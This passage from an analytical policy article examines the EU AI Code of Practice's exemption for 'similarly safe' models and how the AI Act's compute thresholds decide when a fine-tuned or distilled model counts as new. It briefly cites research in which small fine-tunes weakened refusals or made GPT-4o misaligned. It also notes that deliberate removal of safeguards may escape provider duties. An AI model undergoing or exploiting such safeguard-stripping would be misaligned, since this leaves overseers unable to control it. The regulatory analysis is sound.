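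CSET criticises the limited publication of summaries because it reduces outside scrutiny of companies' safety practices. The effect is especially awkward for "similarly safe or safer" models, because claiming this status excuses a company from publishing the summary in which outsiders might have found the claim, so the public may never see it.

Another objection is that older models can serve as references even if nobody has assessed them under the Code, and some of them were highly capable. The chairs' statement lists Claude 4 Opus among the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. According to METR, its developer, Anthropic, had decided as a precaution that the model might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk, and had added safeguards to match. A new model with the same knowledge of biology but weaker safeguards would be considerably more dangerous.

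Such a model should not qualify, because the company must consider differences in safety mitigations as well as benchmark scores. The concession also matters less as the field advances. A new model that relies on a reference model from mid-2025 can be only slightly more capable than the reference in the relevant area, and today's flagship models are much more capable than that. The drafters could still have set an end date for the concession, but did not.

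Because the Code tolerates minor gains, a company might be able to chain comparisons, measuring each new model against the previous one. Suppose a reference model scores 40 on a test of hacking ability and each successor scores two points higher than the last. Each gain might be minor, but after ten releases the score would be 60. If the company had to compare every release with the original model, it would lose the exemption much earlier.

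The Code neither expressly permits nor forbids such chains. A newer reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, and whether a model that skipped outside evaluation has done so is debatable. A company could argue that it has, because the exemption is part of the assessment's own rules. But the six-month rule describes the skipped work as exempted parts of the full assessment that the company may later have to complete, which suggests that the assessment is incomplete without them. The second reading is more convincing because, under one of the recitals, signatories should interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

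Even if chains are allowed, the company must check every release against the risk limits it set in advance (Measure 4.1). A long series of small gains should eventually cross one of those limits. This check protects against gradual drift only if the company's own tests are good, because no outsider would have to examine any model in the chain.

A comparison with another company's model would be harder to verify. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. A signatory could run the same tests on both models if it had the other model's parameters. Otherwise, it would need a very wide safety margin.

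### Use by signatories and official guidance

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Outsiders can't easily tell how often these companies use the "similarly safe or safer model" category, because the companies send their full Model Reports to the AI Office and do not have to publish summaries for models that qualify.

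METR's template shows how a company could write the category into its Framework. It repeats the conditions of Appendix 2 almost unchanged and commits the company to documenting every claim of similarity in its Model Reports. It is more lenient than the Code in letting the company reduce its monitoring after release for the risks in question, whereas Measure 3.5 lifts only one part of that monitoring, the duty to give outside evaluators free access. METR presents the document as an example that may not fully comply with the Code.

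The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses with signatories how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July 2026 discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses, which involve a different kind of comparison. Under such a clause, a company may consider advancing its own model's capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Appendix 2 does not support this argument, since a competitor's model cannot be a safe reference model if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

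According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by mid-2027. The Commission has already published a detailed interpretation of Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses that commitment's wording, context and purpose and turns the result into a checklist. Appendix 2 needs interpretation at least as much, especially on how small a "minor" capability gain has to be and whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can serve as the reference for the next one.

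## When a modified model counts as a new model under the AI Act

If a French company downloads an American developer's model, fine-tunes it and sells the result, the AI Act could hold either company responsible for the new version as its provider. The Code's comparison category determines only how much assessment the new version needs, not which company is the provider.

### The basis in the Act

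The Act does not settle who must comply when someone modifies a general-purpose model, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The closest guidance is in two of the Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it but do not create duties. Recital 97 states that developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". Recital 109 limits the duties of anyone who does so to the modification. For example, a modifier can add a description of its changes and its new training data to the existing technical documentation. Neither recital specifies how large a change must be to create a new model.

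The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) takes the same view. Its drafting plan says that modifiers should have duties only in clearly specified cases, which it leaves to the AI Office to define. Even in those cases, the duties under Article 53 (the paperwork for every general-purpose model) and Article 55 should cover only the modification, "as appropriate".

### One third of the original compute

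The Commission did so in July 2025, eight days after the final Code, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Commission's guidelines define a downstream modifier as someone other than the original provider who changes a model and does not act on the provider's behalf. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to how general or capable the model is, or to the systemic risk it poses. As an "indicative criterion", the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

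Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A fine-tune of 10^23 operations uses about 0.17% of the original's compute and would have to be 200 times larger to reach the threshold.

Even a fine-tune of 10^23 operations is large. For a common type of language model, the guidelines estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). If the original model has 500 billion parameters, this fine-tune covers about 33 billion tokens, and a modifier would need about 6.7 trillion to reach the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications may be large enough and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

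The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number would catch modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones. But under the fraction, an outsider could use 1.9 × 10^25 operations to modify a model as large as this one without reaching the threshold, although a company that used the same amount to train its own model would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. The guidelines also do not specify whether a series of smaller modifications counts together toward the threshold.

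Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fallback applies:

- for an original with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24;
- for any other original, it is a third of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

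In the example, the fallback is a sixth of the normal threshold. A modification of 5 × 10^24 operations uses about 8% of the original model's compute, which is well below the normal threshold but above the fallback that applies when the modifier doesn't know the original figure. Modifiers of large models therefore have good reason to ask for that figure before they start.

If a modifier crosses the threshold with a model that has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must then also notify the Commission within two weeks and comply with Article 55. The modifier can contest the systemic-risk classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to lift the classification.

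### A provider's own later versions

The one-third threshold does not apply to a provider that changes its own model. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main training run that builds its general abilities. Everything the provider develops from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. The consultation draft allowed a provider's own changes to create a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), but the Commission dropped this from the final text.

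In its answers to questions on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission says it is hard to draw a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes, and for now it prefers a rule that gives companies legal certainty. A release with a new name and much better abilities may therefore legally be the same model as its predecessor, and outsiders may need unpublished details of its training to find out.

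This can also affect deadlines. The Commission accepts that a version released today may still benefit from the August 2027 deadline for older models if it comes from the same pre-training run as one of them.

Under this rule, the provider does not need a new set of documents for each version, but Article 55 still requires it to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously. It therefore remains responsible for a fine-tune that makes the model more dangerous. The provider also has to keep counting compute. If it pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it, the total passes 10^25 and the Act presumes systemic risk.

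It can be unclear who has modified a model when its developer lets customers fine-tune it through an online service without giving them its weights (its parameters). The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor. A developer that does not share the weights might therefore remain responsible for its customers' fine-tunes.

### Four cases

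The following cases all start from the same original, a fully assessed model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train.

| Case | Provider of the result | New model in law? | Use of the Code's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own fine-tune (10^23 operations) | The original provider | No | Can reduce outside evaluation |
| An outsider's small fine-tune (10^23) | Not the outsider, under the threshold | Normally no | None for the outsider |
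| An outsider's very large fine-tune (3 × 10^25) | The outsider | Yes | Available for risks that have not materially increased |
| A distilled student trained from scratch | Whoever has it trained and sells it | Probably | Relevant only if the student has systemic risk |

In the first case, the two versions are legally the same model, but the company can still compare them under Appendix 2 of the Code and may not need outside evaluators for some risks. They would be the same model even if the company used 3 × 10^25 operations for the fine-tune, so the size of the fine-tune doesn't affect who is responsible.

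The outsider in the second case has no duties as a model provider under the indicative criterion, so the Code has none to reduce. It may still have duties for the product it builds. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk AI system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that repurposing a system can move it into a higher risk tier.

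In the third case, the outsider has used half as much compute as the original developer and becomes a provider. It is unclear how far recital 109 then limits the outsider's obligations. Under the guidelines, the documentation need only describe the modification, and the copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the data used for it. But the guidelines do not repeat this limit for Article 55, although the Code's drafters had wanted it to apply there too.

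A strict limit would make little sense for safety testing. If the original model can give detailed information about viruses and the modification weakens its refusals, the danger comes from the combination. The modifier could probably reuse the original provider's test results for anything it has not changed, but would have to test the modified model as a whole. A modifier that has signed the Code could also claim that its model is similarly safe for some risks, if it knows enough about the original. That claim would be difficult to make for any risk that the additional training affects, since companies seldom use so much compute without expecting large gains.

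### Distillation and the cost of training data

The student in the fourth case starts with fresh weights and learns from text that the original model generates. An outsider who trains the student has not modified the original model, so the one-third threshold does not apply and the outsider is the provider of a new model.

Whether the student is a new model is less certain if the original provider trains it. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Their annex on compute mentions parent models used in distillation "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which is consistent with either answer. The better reading is that the student is a new model, because it has a large training run of its own.

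As a new model, the student has systemic risk only if it meets the Act's conditions itself. To check the 10^25 threshold, the student's provider adds up the compute used to train it and to generate its training data, including any discarded data. The provider can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible data and to train the original model.

Suppose that the original has 500 billion parameters and writes 5 trillion tokens, and that the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on all of them. Training the student takes about 6 × 10^23 operations. Generating text usually takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the data cost about 5 × 10^24. The total is 5.6 × 10^24, and the Act does not presume systemic risk. If the company instead generates 10 trillion tokens and keeps the better half, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^25, just over the threshold,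 although the student is no larger and has read no more text. (The guidelines accept estimates within 30%, so this result is too close to be certain.)

Unless the Commission designates a new model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, it does not expect the provider to notify it or follow the safety rules. The provider then has no systemic-risk duties to reduce, so it has no use for the Code's "safely derived model" category. This gives companies a reason to describe their distilled models as new, because a small distilled model falls under Article 55 whatever its compute if it counts as a version of the flagship, but may not if it counts as a separate model.

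### The dispute over compute as a test

The Commission's main arguments for the threshold are certainty and a light burden on small companies. A modifier can estimate its compute before training, without running any safety tests. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that those that make only a small change "should not be unduly burdened". In its general FAQ, the Commission adds that the high threshold leaves out most fine-tuning.

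The argument about burden is much stronger for models with systemic risk than for ordinary models. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide for companies from artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the duties of general-purpose model providers "manageable", and under recital 109 a modifier has to document only its own changes. But a ten-person firm that fine-tunes a frontier model to answer insurance questions could not realistically test whether the result helps someone build a biological weapon.

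The argument against the threshold is that compute measures the amount of training, not its purpose. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on only 6,000 examples. If each example had 500 tokens, training the 500-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take about 9 × 10^18 operations, roughly one two-millionth of the threshold. Both papers predate the guidelines and neither proposes a legal test, but their results show that a modification far too small to make someone a provider can still make a model more dangerous.

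The Commission partly concedes this point, calling compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when it explains its 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. In the third draft, the Code's drafters also wanted to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". The appliedAI Institute for Europe had proposed that the Code use a test based on significant new risks.

The guidelines leave some room for a test of this kind, because compute is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, treats the compute threshold as a presumption, subject to case-by-case assessment. On that reading, someone who deliberately removes a frontier model's safeguards could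 become the provider of the modified model after a very small fine-tune.

But the Commission has not clearly committed to this. The guidelines expressly allow exceptions in both directions to the 10^23 threshold, but they contain no such clause for modifiers. The general FAQ treats the one-third threshold as the rule itself.

In practice, the original provider has to account for most small modifications. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards. If the model's weights are public, the provider would have to test before release how easily others can remove the safeguards, because it cannot withdraw the weights afterwards.

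This division of labour makes sense for ordinary fine-tuning, because one company can assess a common danger more thoroughly than thousands of modifiers can. It works less well when a modifier wants to make a model dangerous, because that person has no duties as a provider unless the Commission considers factors other than compute. A risk-based exception for deliberate removal of safeguards would close this gap without affecting the insurance firm. But it would be harder to enforce, especially against individuals who publish modified models anonymously.

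The Commission has said its approach may change as modifications grow. The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI, but these are probably mistakes because the contents it describes match the 2025 text.

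Mayer Brown's summary of the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, lists no amendment on modified models. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. This changes who supervises those systems but does not affect who counts as a model's provider.

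The Commission may also revise the compute thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold, the fallback threshold for modifiers of models with systemic risk would rise too, because the guidelines set it at a third of that figure.
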